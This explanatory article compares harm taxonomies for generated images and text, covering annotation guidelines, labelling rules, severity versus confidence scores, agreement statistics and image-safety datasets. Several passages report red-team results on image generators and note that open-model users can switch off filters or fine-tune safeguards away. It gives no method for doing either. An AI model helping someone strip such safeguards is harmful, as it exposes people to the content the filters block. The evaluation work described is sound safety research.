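# Harm taxonomies for generated images and video, compared with those for text

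## What a harm taxonomy is and how it is applied

A harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harmful content, often with subcategories, that people and programs use to decide whether an AI system's output is unacceptable. Violence, sexual content and hate are typical categories, but beyond these the lists differ considerably. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the non-profit research institute Ai2, describes 26 taxonomies. The safety checks for Meta's language model Llama 2 covered three risk areas, the dataset BeaverTails has 14 categories, and Anthropic's early attempts to provoke its own models into harmful answers produced a list of 20. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AIR 2024 taxonomy, which draws on government regulations and company policies,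 has 314 risks in four tiers. Some entries in Ai2's catalogue classify things other than content. One covers the dangerous capabilities of models, such as cyber-offence, and another covers the ways in which AI products fail to work. Neither helps an annotator (a person who labels items) judge an image.

A company that runs an image generator can write its usage policy around the categories. Annotators then label example pictures by category, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories. Testers use the same categories to break down the generator's failures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on an image generator, includes such a breakdown. OpenAI's testers wrote prompts meant to provoke forbidden pictures. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models, 1.09% of the prompts led to a forbidden picture that the safeguards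 would have let through. The share ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The zero is weak evidence, because the extremism percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 39 prompts. The safeguards also worked differently by category. Filters stopped 89.1% of the sexual prompts, whereas 87.7% of the hate prompts produced a harmless picture.

Programs have to do most of this work because of the volume. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to a company figure reported in Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Looking at each one for ten seconds would take roughly 280,000 people working full time.

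### From definition to classifier

In a hypothetical example, a generated picture shows a boxer resting between rounds, with a cut over one eye and blood on his glove. Does the picture belong in the violence category?

The definition comes first. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a taxonomy that OpenAI used for text. It defines violence as content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence". The boxer probably counts under that wording. But the same taxonomy exempts neutral depictions of violence in context, and a sports picture could well be one, so the definition alone does not settle whether the boxer counts.

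The annotation guideline, a longer document with worked examples and rulings on borderline cases, has to close that gap. One way to write it is as yes/no questions. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe output from image generators, uses the question of whether a picture shows, suggests or implies self-harm, and lists nooses, cutting, overdose and the aftermath as things that count. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) instead splits a moderation policy into rules about content (what is in the picture), context (the setting) and justification (the purpose of showing it). For the boxer, the content is blood and a cut, the context is a regulated sport, and the justification might be a magazine illustration. A guideline could then exempt sports injuries unless the wound fills the frame. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, which led to inconsistent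 labels that confused the model. They regularly discussed ambiguous cases with annotators and then rewrote the instructions.

A label is an annotator's or program's statement that an item falls in a category. Suppose three annotators look at the boxer; two mark violence and one does not. Somebody now has to turn three labels into one, and the choice of rule decides the outcome:

- Under a majority vote the boxer is violent. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023) used this rule and kept any label that at least two of three annotators had chosen.
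- Under full consensus he is not. The developers of *LionGuard* (2024), a text classifier whose three labellers were language models, compared the two rules and trained on consensus labels, which were more accurate in their tests.
- Under a soft label the boxer scores 0.67, the share of annotators who marked violence. The developers of *Bielik Guard* (2026), a classifier for Polish text, trained on such shares and applied a cut-off of 60% only where they needed a yes or no.

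A fourth option is to discard the item. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) let five annotators answer safe, unsafe or uncertain, and excluded from its comparison any text with no single winning answer or with "uncertain" as the winner. This makes the test data cleaner but removes the hardest cases, so a classifier's score on the remaining texts will tend to overstate its performance.

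In the last step, engineers train the classifier on many labelled items. For each new item, it then returns a confidence score for each category, usually from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning greater confidence that the category applies. The classifier of Markov and colleagues returned eight scores, one for each of five broad categories and three especially severe subcategories. Whoever deploys a classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which an item counts as a violation.

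Every earlier step affects those scores. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Their classifier did better on test data that followed their own taxonomy, but Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's categories. They took this as evidence that training labels and intended use must share a taxonomy. Bavalatti and colleagues found a related problem when they pooled eight open datasets of prompts for image generators. The original authors had used labels such as "NSFW" and "sexual content" interchangeably, so Bavalatti's team discarded all the labels and sorted the prompts again by one taxonomy.

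Some newer systems skip the step of training a model on the policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a general-purpose model received the policy's labels, with ten labelled precedents for each, when it judged a post. Changing the policy then requires a new document rather than retraining. The boxer is still as hard to classify, because putting a vague definition in a prompt instead of a guideline doesn't make it clearer.

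### Where a filter can sit

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. These models are trained to remove noise from captioned pictures. To generate a picture, they start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's prompt. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) also describes other designs, including the first DALL-E, which built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The differences matter little for moderation, because in each design the prompt exists before generation begins and the finished picture exists only at the end.

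An image generator's content can be filtered at five points, and OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes checks at all of them: on the training data, on the request before it reaches the generator, on any picture the user uploads for editing, on that upload and the prompt together, and on the finished picture before the user sees it. Text-to-video systems have more to check because they produce a sequence of frames, often with sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2* card lists checks on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions.

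Most of these filters protect only services the company runs itself. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that a user who downloads an open model can switch off the external filters, leaving only the safeguards the developers added during training, and that further training on explicit pictures can undo those too.

### Prompt, picture and pair

A check can apply to the prompt, the image, or both together (the prompt-image pair). The results can differ because a prompt that looks safe sometimes produces a harmful image, and a model may produce a harmless image from a harmful prompt.

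OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compared the first two checks. Its testers generated 3,112 pictures from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader found that 685 violated policy, based on the consensus of ten judgments. The prompt check would have caught 529 of these and the picture check 598. Only the prompt check would have caught 60, only the picture check would have caught 129 (by subtraction), and both would have missed 27. So checking the picture catches more violations than checking the prompt, at least on this test, but the prompt carries information that the picture lacks. The figures cover only forbidden pictures, so they don't show how many harmless ones each check would block.

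Some harms appear only when a prompt and its image are considered together. Suppose a user asks for "a photo of a terrorist", as someone might for a news illustration, and the generator returns a portrait of a bearded man in Muslim dress. The request and the portrait are each ordinary, but together they make a stereotype. The automated judge in *Keep It CALM* receives only the image, so it would have no basis for flagging the portrait. Bavalatti and colleagues therefore list classifiers for prompt-image pairs as a separate component from classifiers for prompts and for images.

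### Three kinds of label

The simplest label is safe or unsafe. It suits a filter that can only block or allow, but it gives no reason for the decision.

A category label records why an item is harmful, and designers must decide whether an item can have more than one. Markov and colleagues allowed several. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for safety classifiers that handle images and text, assigns each harmful image to one of 15 categories. It uses 55 finer classes within these categories to collect images, but not to label them. Single labels make statistics simpler, but a picture of an assault under a racist banner is both violent and hateful, and a single-label scheme can record only one of the two.

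The third kind grades severity, which is how bad an item is within its category. Markov and colleagues graded sexual text from S0, for medical or educational material, through S1 for erotic content and S2 for acts that could be illegal in real life, up to S3 for anything sexual that involves minors. The grade depends on the kind of wrong involved rather than on explicitness, so an S3 text may be far less explicit than an S1 text. Markov and colleagues also reported that subcategories can reduce disagreement among annotators. Graded labels are more work to collect than safe/unsafe labels, but researchers can convert them to safe/unsafe by choosing a cut-off, and they can't recover the grades from a dataset that has only safe/unsafe labels.

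### Severity and confidence

People easily confuse severity with the confidence score because both are often numbers between 0 and 1. For example, an injury classifier might score two pictures. The first is sharp and well lit, and shows a child with a grazed knee. Its confidence score is 0.97 and its severity is 0.1. The second is dark and blurred, and shows either a mutilated body or a shop dummy. Its confidence score is 0.3, but its severity is 0.95 if it shows a body. A filter that blocks every picture with a confidence score above 0.5 would block the grazed knee and allow the picture that may show a mutilated body.

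Commercial services handle this differently. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers text models on its business platform, defines a probability score and a severity score for each category and notes that one can be high while the other is low. In its sample output, a blocked answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for severity. Developers on that platform can filter on probability alone or on both scores, in which case either score can trigger a block. With suitable thresholds, the combined rule would block the picture of the possible body, but it would still block the picture of the graze. On the Gemini API, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the filter uses only probability. Google illustrates the risk of this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, though a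 reader may find the second more severe. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* shows that image generators are among the models that support such settings.

Human labels can mislead in the same way. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used a four-point scale: "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" and "Completely Harmful". The scale recorded how sure the annotators were, though it looks like a measure of severity. A prompt for a trivial but obvious harm would therefore get the top mark.

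### Measuring agreement

If two annotators apply the same guideline to the same pictures, how often they agree is some indication of how clear the guideline is. The raw percentage is a poor measure, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table below uses invented data for two annotators who marked violence in two sets of 100 pictures.

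| | Violence is rare | Violence is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark violence | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first does | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second does | 4 | 4 |
| Neither does | 90 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each annotator marks 6 of every 100 pictures. Two people marking at random at that rate would both mark a given picture with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.94 × 0.94, so they would agree with probability 0.887. An observed agreement of 0.92 is barely better than that. In the second set, each annotator marks half the pictures, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and an observed agreement of 0.92 is a good result.

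The table uses Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators. Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales. All three depend on how common the category is in the sample, so a lower coefficient in one dataset than in another doesn't necessarily mean the guideline is worse. A high coefficient also doesn't mean that the guideline defines the category well. If all the annotators had learned to exempt sports injuries, they would agree perfectly about the boxer even if the exemption was a mistake.

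Violations are usually rare in the content being moderated. In a random sample of the text traffic that Markov and colleagues studied, 96.57% of items were safe, so an annotator who marked everything safe without reading it would match a careful auditor about 97% of the time. They therefore stopped auditing at random and instead scored annotators, for each category, on ten items that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier rated above 50%.

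## Which categories carry over from text to pictures and which do not

The text taxonomy that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 had five broad categories. OpenAI's current moderation tool accepts both text and pictures and has 13 categories, counting variants, but it checks pictures for fewer than half of them. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the tool's documentation, defines each category and lists the kinds of input it applies to.

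| Category | Accepts pictures? | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Yes | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services |
| Violence | Yes | Content that depicts death, violence or injury |
| Violence, graphic | Yes | The same, in graphic detail |
| Self-harm | Yes | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| Self-harm, intent | Yes | A speaker who is harming themselves or says they intend to |
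| Self-harm, instructions | Yes | Encouragement, advice or instructions for self-harm |
| Sexual, minors | No | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 |
| Harassment | No | Content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language |
| Harassment, threatening | No | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm |
| Hate | No | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate towards a protected group |
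| Hate, threatening | No | Hate that includes violence or serious harm |
| Illicit | No | Advice or instructions for illicit acts |
| Illicit, violent | No | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon |

According to OpenAI, a picture sent without any text gets a score of 0 in the seven text-only categories. These zeros mean that the classifier didn't check the picture for those categories, whereas a score near 0 normally indicates high confidence that a category doesn't apply. A developer who got a hate score of 0 for each of 10,000 generated pictures would therefore have learned nothing about hate. The documentation's sample output for a frame from a war film differs slightly, with a harassment score of 0.0012 instead of 0. A separate field is a better guide because it lists the kinds of input behind each score. For the war film, it lists "image" under violence and nothing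 under harassment.

Adding text to a picture doesn't make the hate score cover the picture. If a picture shows rats pouring out of a mosque and the accompanying message is "Our new neighbours", the score can reflect only those three harmless words.

OpenAI's safety tests for Images 2.5 had a hate category. This tool doesn't check pictures for hate, though, so a developer who relies on it needs another check. The definition of sexual content with minors would fit pictures, but such pictures raise legal problems, and problems of judging age, that the other categories don't.

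### Asserting and depicting

The definitions suggest why the other six text-only categories are hard to extend. Harassment, hate and illicit advice, as OpenAI defines them, are mostly speech acts, meaning things a person does by saying something, such as inciting, promoting or advising. The definition of violence depends on what the content depicts and doesn't require a speaker, so it applies to a photograph as easily as to a paragraph.

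A writer can use a sentence to threaten readers, instruct them, or deny that something happened. A picture without words shows a scene, but its maker can't easily use it to deny that the scene happened or to tell viewers to copy it. Text moderators therefore ask what the writer is doing with the words. For a picture, the useful questions are what it shows, whom it shows, and how real it looks.

OpenAI's split doesn't follow this line exactly. One of the self-harm categories that apply to pictures requires a speaker who states an intention. Another covers instructions, so the tool can flag a picture that teaches someone to hurt themselves, but it can't flag one that teaches someone to build a bomb.

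When developers do extend a speech-act category to pictures, its meaning tends to change. The automated judge in *Keep It CALM* has one question on harassment, which covers stalking, restraint and unwanted touching, and another on illegal activity, which covers theft, drugs and vandalism. OpenAI's example of illicit text is "how to shoplift", while the equivalent for this judge is a picture of a shoplifter. The two categories barely overlap, because a shoplifting manual needn't show a shoplifter, and a picture of one gives very little instruction.

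Harassment changes in the same way, from messages that harass someone to pictures that show one person harassing another. Read literally, the question would flag an anti-bullying poster. It could also miss a picture of a schoolboy that his classmates doctored to humiliate him by putting him in a dress, because the judge sees only the picture, which doesn't show anyone harassing him. The illegal-activity question is even broader. It includes arrest and imprisonment, so a picture of police making a lawful arrest would count. That may be acceptable in an experiment that compares image generators, but a news publisher couldn't use it as a moderation policy.

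A harm can also change category between the request and the picture. Giakoumoglou and colleagues turned news captions into unsafe prompts and gave them to five open image generators. Their self-harm prompts produced unsafe content in 34.5% of cases, mostly graphic violence. A picture of a bleeding arm, for example, doesn't show who made the cut, so an annotator might label it self-harm after reading the prompt but gore from the picture alone.

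People treat photographs as evidence that something happened, which is the main difficulty for the idea that pictures depict and don't assert. A photorealistic picture of a senator in handcuffs works as a claim that police arrested her, even without a caption, while a watercolour of the same scene does not. Text has no close equivalent, since a sentence makes the same claim in any typeface. A taxonomy for pictures therefore needs a category for depictions realistic enough to work like assertions.

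### Separate lists for pictures and text

One response is to write separate taxonomies for text and pictures. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniSAFE*, where they tested models that can produce both. They argue that the safety principles are the same but the specific risks vary considerably. Their list for pictures has seven categories and 15 subcategories, and their list for text has nine categories and 21 subcategories.

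Six categories appear for both text and pictures: violence, sexual content, hate, illicit and dangerous content, forgery and manipulation, and disturbing content. Only pictures have a legal rights category, which covers copyrighted characters, logos and the use of a person's likeness to sell things. Only text has categories for cybersecurity, privacy, and economic harm and scams.

Leaving cybersecurity out of the picture list makes sense, because malicious code has to run and a picture of code can't. Leaving out privacy is harder to justify. Lee and colleagues based the text category on evidence that language models can repeat personal data from their training, but a picture can also contain a readable address. Part of the difference comes from how the taxonomies classify similar content. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image generators, has a privacy domain that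 covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Lee and colleagues put similar content under forgery and legal rights. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), whose taxonomy draws on the policies of image platforms and large technology companies, also includes copyright, along with politically sensitive content. Taxonomies designed for pictures therefore tend to cover ownership and identity, though under different category names.

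The shared categories also differ in content. Lee and colleagues divide violence in text into threats, incitement, graphic descriptions and self-harm, and violence in pictures into interpersonal harm, gore and self-harm. Threats and incitement are speech acts and have no subcategories of their own for pictures, where the nearest equivalent is a scene with an assault or a brandished weapon. The forgery category for pictures covers the senator in handcuffs, because it forbids fabricated arrests and political events, but it allows clearly fictional scenes with a disclaimer.

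Each subcategory in *UniSAFE* states what a model should not produce and what it can produce. Lee and colleagues added the permissions because models often refuse harmless requests. A model should not show exposed organs for shock, for example, but it can present medical images neutrally. Stating both is particularly helpful for pictures, because a forbidden picture and a permitted one may show the same organs.

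Lee and colleagues then compared how often models produced harmful output, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL were also among the models tested. GPT-5's rate was between 26.4% and 34.8% on the four picture tasks and between 5.5% and 12.7% on the three text tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that models are less safe when they produce pictures. The gap is large, but the picture and text tests differed in ways that weaken the comparison. The researchers wrote 781 descriptions of harmful output for pictures and a separate 1,226 for text, so the picture prompts may have been harder to handle safely. For Gemini 2.5, they also used one model for pictures and another for text.

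Some open models showed the reverse pattern on the more complicated tasks. OmniGen2 produced harmful pictures in 17.4% of the tests that edited a picture over several turns and in 26.1% of those that combined two pictures, compared with 32.8% to 44.3% on the text tasks. The lower rates may reflect limited ability more than safety, because a model that can't carry out a complicated edit can't produce a harmful one either.

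### Slogans, diagrams and hate symbols

Pictures that contain words are an obvious problem for a division between asserting and depicting. If a generated picture shows a man holding a placard with a racist slogan, the slogan asserts something, so the text definition of hate applies to it, but OpenAI's tool wouldn't give a usable hate score for the picture. A developer could extract the words with text-recognition software and submit them as text. That would catch the slogan but leave out who is asserting it. A poster showing only the slogan addresses the viewer directly, while the picture of the man shows somebody else making the assertion, as an illustration in a history textbook might. The extracted words would be identical, so a text category can help with words in a picture only if someone also considers the rest of the picture.

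A diagram can instruct without showing anything violent. A line drawing of a bomb with numbered arrows showing the order of assembly contains no injury and no crime in progress, so a category based on what the picture depicts could miss it. Lee and colleagues deal with this by splitting illicit content into depiction and enablement. Depiction would cover a glamorous picture of a burglar at a window, and enablement covers step-by-step instructions and component specifications, including those in a picture. The diagram clearly falls under enablement, but its severity is difficult to judge because it may be useless if the generator has put the arrows in the wrong order, and most annotators won't know whether it has.

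Hate symbols seem easier to carry over because they are visible, though a picture can omit the context needed to judge them. Li and colleagues list them as a separate category under hate, alongside racism and stereotyping, and *Keep It CALM* includes them in its hate question. Under a literal reading of either list, a picture of a Nazi uniform in a museum, with a swastika on the armband, counts as hate. *UniSAFE* would probably allow it, because its hate category permits neutral reporting, educational analysis, and records of hateful incidents that clearly reject prejudice. But in a museum the rejection is usually in the text beside the uniform, which may be illegible in the picture. If the generator frames the uniform more tightly, it also cuts out the glass case, and the picture shows the swastika without its museum setting.

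The prompt can help here, for instance if it asks for an exhibition about the Holocaust. It can also mislead, since a user who wants a flattering picture of a Nazi uniform can add the word "museum" to the request. A swastika's surroundings can show whether it is a Nazi symbol at all, because Hindus, Buddhists and Jains use it as a religious symbol, for example on temple doors.

Hate is harder for programs to recognise than sexual content. Li and colleagues trained a classifier called ImageGuard, which had an F1 score of 0.930 for sexual content and 0.619 for hate. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. The gap fits the view that a category carries over more easily when the evidence for it is visible in the picture, though the hate score doesn't separate symbols from the rest of the category.

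### Sorting image prompts by a general taxonomy

A taxonomy that covers enough kinds of harm may not need a separate version for pictures. The review by Bavalatti and colleagues partly tests this idea. They sorted their 119,561 pooled prompts into the 16 second-tier categories of AIR 2024. They also added two categories, "benign" for prompts with no explicit request for harm and "harmful – other" for harmful prompts that fitted nowhere else. A language model, GPT-4o mini, gave each prompt one category, and the researchers checked 1,316 of its labels by hand.

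About 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content and 25.6% were benign. No other harmful category exceeded 7.72%, and discrimination, misinformation and criminal activity were among those with little coverage. These figures describe what researchers have collected and are weak evidence of what users ask for. One dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, supplied 55,993 of the prompts (47%), which its creators produced by captioning explicit pictures. Without it, the sexual share would be far smaller. A detector trained on the whole pool would still have many examples of nudity to learn from and very few of most other harms.

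The "harmful – other" category contained 6.56% of the prompts, or roughly 7,800. In the manual check, only 49% of the sampled prompts in that category belonged there, so the true share of prompts with harms that the AIR taxonomy leaves out could be quite different.

Accuracy varied widely elsewhere too:

| Category | Share of checked labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.75 |
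| Discrimination and bias | 0.62 |
| Fundamental rights | 0.39 |

The figure for fundamental rights comes from about 30 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56. Bavalatti and colleagues say accuracy was low because many of these prompts belonged in several categories and the method allowed only one.

The new labels often differed from the datasets' original labels. Most prompts originally labelled as discrimination or bias ended up under sexual content, and a large share of those labelled as criminal activity ended up under economic harm. Since the sexual content labels were nearly always correct in the manual check, most of the prompts moved to that category probably do ask for sexual pictures. Their original labels may still be right, because a picture that sexualises a woman to demean her belongs in both categories.

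The benign category can also hide harmful outputs, because Bavalatti and colleagues define it to include innocent prompts that researchers wrote to test whether a model would produce stereotypes. "A photo of a nurse" is benign under any taxonomy of requests, but the resulting picture may be harmful, and judging that sometimes requires looking at hundreds of pictures.

### Stereotypes across many pictures

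A single picture can be a stereotype, such as a Mexican man asleep under a sombrero next to a cactus, and an annotator can label it. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected judgments of this kind in the Global South. Community members gave an image generator harmless prompts, looked for harms specific to their region and culture, and assigned each one to one of four categories. If none fitted, they chose "other harm type" and described the harm. The researchers then used a language model to look for new patterns in these descriptions. Unlike a fixed list written by the company, this approach can find stereotypes that nobody there would recognise.

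Other stereotypes appear only across many pictures. If a user asks for a surgeon and receives a picture of a man, nothing is wrong with the picture, but if 100 requests produce 97 men, the generator is depicting surgery as a job for men. Finding this harm requires a statistic for the whole set, because each picture would pass as safe on its own.

Li and colleagues propose one. They wrote 236 neutral prompts of the form "a person who is…" or "a person who has…", and completed them with character traits, appearances, activities and diseases. ImageGuard sorts the people in the resulting pictures into two genders, four age groups and five racial groups. The shares of the groups form a distribution, P, which Li and colleagues compare with an even split, Q. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

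D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

With n groups and an even split, Q(x) is 1/n for every group, and the formula reduces to log n − H(P). H(P) is the entropy of P, −Σ P(x) log P(x), which is largest when all groups are equally common. Dividing by log n puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised divergence = 1 − H(P)/log n

A score of 0 means that all groups appear equally often and a score of 1 means that only one group appears, so lower scores are fairer. The paper confusingly describes models with scores near 0 as having "minimal gender fairness". If Li and colleagues had measured the divergence from Q to P instead of from P to Q, the result would be infinite whenever a group was missing.

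For a set of pictures with 100% men and 0% women, the entropy is 0, because there is no uncertainty about the gender of the next person. The score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. For an 80/20 split, with logarithms to base 2:

H(P) = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722

Since log₂ 2 is 1, the score is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278. The same calculation for other splits shows that the score rises slowly at first:

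| Gender split | Normalised divergence |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.029 |
| 80/20 | 0.278 |
| 90/10 | 0.531 |
| 100/0 | 1 |

At a score of 0.278, men outnumber women four to one, so reading it as "28% unfair" would underestimate the imbalance. In Li and colleagues' results, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a gender score of 0.002, a split of about 53/47, and Show-o has 0.394, or about 85/15.

The scores for race were mostly worse, ranging from 0.204 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.833 for PixArt-α. A score of 0.833 could mean that one racial group accounts for 95% of the people and the other four share the rest equally. These scores are less certain than those for gender, because they depend on how well ImageGuard classifies people by race. On pictures from the generator HunyuanDiT, its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.841 for gender but only 0.318 for race.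 HunyuanDiT's pictures were heavily skewed towards some racial groups, and kappa tends to be low in skewed samples, so 0.318 may understate how often ImageGuard was right.

An even split is also a debatable target. No country has five racial groups of equal size, and some diseases are much more common in one sex, so an accurate set of pictures would sometimes get a poor score. People also disagree about which imbalances count as bias.

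Even with a good classifier and an agreed target, the measure can miss a stereotype. It doesn't record which group is more common, so a set with 80% men gets the same score as a set with 80% women. It also doesn't record what people are doing. If a generator draws 100 surgeons, 90 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women, each set scores 0.531 on its own. The combined set has 100 men and 100 women, so it scores 0. Li and colleagues chose neutral descriptions over occupations for their prompts, so their test wouldn't reveal this pattern.

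## How image datasets define labels and severity

A label in an image-safety dataset can describe a prompt, a picture, or a picture under a particular policy, so the violence labels in two datasets may have different meanings. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), one of the early datasets. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presented a dataset for training a family of classifiers of the same name. The table compares both datasets with Li and colleagues' T2ISafety and with *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

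| Dataset | Categories | What the label describes | Who or what assigned it | Form of the label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 7 | A prompt | A keyword search and two classifiers | Category, and share of pictures flagged | 4,703 prompts |
| LlavaGuard | 9 | A picture under a policy | People | Category, and one of four ratings | 5,466 samples |
| T2ISafety | 44, in 12 groups | A picture | Ten annotators | Safe, or unsafe with one category | 68,000 pictures |
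| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 14, in 6 groups | A prompt and the pictures made from it | GPT-4o and people | One or more categories, with a reason | 6,432 prompts and 20,792 pictures |

### Who assigns the labels

Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P dataset from prompts on Lexica, a website that stores prompts people have written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They chose seven concepts: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched for 26 related keywords and kept the prompts behind the first 250 pictures for each keyword. Lexica ranks pictures by how closely they match the query, so a prompt's category records which search found it. Li and colleagues later criticised I2P for its lack of quality control.

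To score each prompt, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures from it and ran two classifiers on them, NudeNet for exposed genitals and Q16 for a wide range of inappropriate content. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Some of these were false alarms. The researchers estimated the false positive rate at roughly 9%, the overall share still flagged after they applied their strongest countermeasure.

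Unsafe Diffusion, a 2023 dataset, also used prompts from Lexica. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports that it contains 434 prompts in five categories, on subjects including pornography, violence, disturbing content and hate speech.

For T2ISafety, two human annotators independently labelled each image as safe or unsafe and gave a category if it was unsafe. If they disagreed on either point, a third annotator labelled the image and the majority decided. A majority vote can't resolve cases where all three give different answers, though. Where an image had several unsafe elements, the annotators recorded only the predominant one.

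*T2I-RiskyPrompt* collected 12,251 prompts, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o proposed categories, and people verified them. The paper then used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to generate pictures from the prompts, and dropped any prompt whose pictures didn't show the intended content. About a sixth of the remaining prompts have two or more labels.

This filtering appears to work. When the developers ran several datasets through eight generators, classifiers flagged 74.1% of the images from the filtered prompts, compared with 45.5% for Unsafe Diffusion and 32.0% for I2P. Including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among the eight gave the filtered prompts an advantage, but these prompts also had the highest rate on each of the other six generators.

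LlavaGuard differs from the other datasets in the source of its images. Most of T2ISafety's images are generated, whereas Helff and colleagues started LlavaGuard with photographs from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection for research on moral judgment. They then added image results from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100 images. They suggest adding synthetic images in future.

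Such differences affect how well a classifier scores on another team's labels. Li and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.400 for LlavaGuard on their toxicity pictures and 0 on their privacy pictures, while their own ImageGuard scored 0.779 and 0.875. LlavaGuard scored 0 because the test required the correct category as well as the correct verdict, and LlavaGuard has no category for public figures, identity documents or intellectual property. The order reversed on Helff and colleagues' test set, where ImageGuard had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe pictures) of 71.0% and the larger LlavaGuard model had 90.8%.

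A less obvious mismatch appeared on SMID, where LlavaGuard scored only 0.666 even though much of its training data came from that dataset. Li and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if it had a low moral rating, but a photograph of a polluted river might well be rated low without breaking any content policy.

### Definitions and written reasons

The number of categories in a dataset is a poor measure of how finely it divides harm. Eleven of T2ISafety's 44 categories are demographic groups, such as "male" and "elderly", which Li and colleagues need for their fairness measure. Five of the other 33 are types of identity document, including membership cards, while self-harm is a single category.

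Datasets also differ in whether assigning a category to an image means judging it unsafe. T2ISafety gives categories only to unsafe images, while LlavaGuard can assign a category to an image and still rate it safe. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs for training object recognition. It placed about 105,000 of them in one of its nine categories but rated only about 20,000 unsafe. In the category for weapons and substance abuse, it rated 11,000 of 36,000 unsafe. A researcher who later wants a stricter rule on weapons can start from all 36,000, whereas a dataset that categorizes only violations would have no category recorded for the 25,000 rated safe.

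*T2I-RiskyPrompt* adds a written reason to each label, naming the visual element that makes the picture risky. In practice, most reasons are more like a third level of categories than descriptions of individual pictures. Three standard reasons account for 99% of the bloody content, and the most common is visible blood from violence, self-harm, abuse, fighting or surgery.

The reasons are still valuable because they show what annotators applied, which sometimes differs from the definition. The dataset defines explicit pornography as nudity, sexual acts or genitals shown "with the intent to arouse". But the most common reason, accounting for 38% of the category, is exposed genitals, breasts or buttocks regardless of context or artistic intent. A generated imitation of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, which shows a bare breast, would count as explicit pornography under that reason but not under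 the definition. Similarly, the definition for logos covers only unauthorised use, but the only reason given is that a company's logo is visible, because annotators can't tell from an image whether the logo was licensed.

Some definitions ignore context. Bloody content, for example, means any image featuring blood, including medical pictures and accidents, so a picture of a boxer with a cut over his eye would count.

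The developers also used the reasons to improve detection. They described the risky elements to a model that reads both images and text, and asked it whether the picture contained them. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, rose from 71.0% with category definitions to 91.8% with reasons. The largest gain was in illegal trade, from 2.4% to 86.0%. A picture can show "cash hidden in newspapers" but not whether a trade is illegal.

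These figures overstate what a moderation service could achieve. They cover only risky pictures, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. The reasons also came from people who had already examined pictures made from the same prompts, and a service would not have such reasons for a new picture. In one category, explicit pornography, adding reasons lowered the score of the same model's 7B version from 91.4% to 60.4%.

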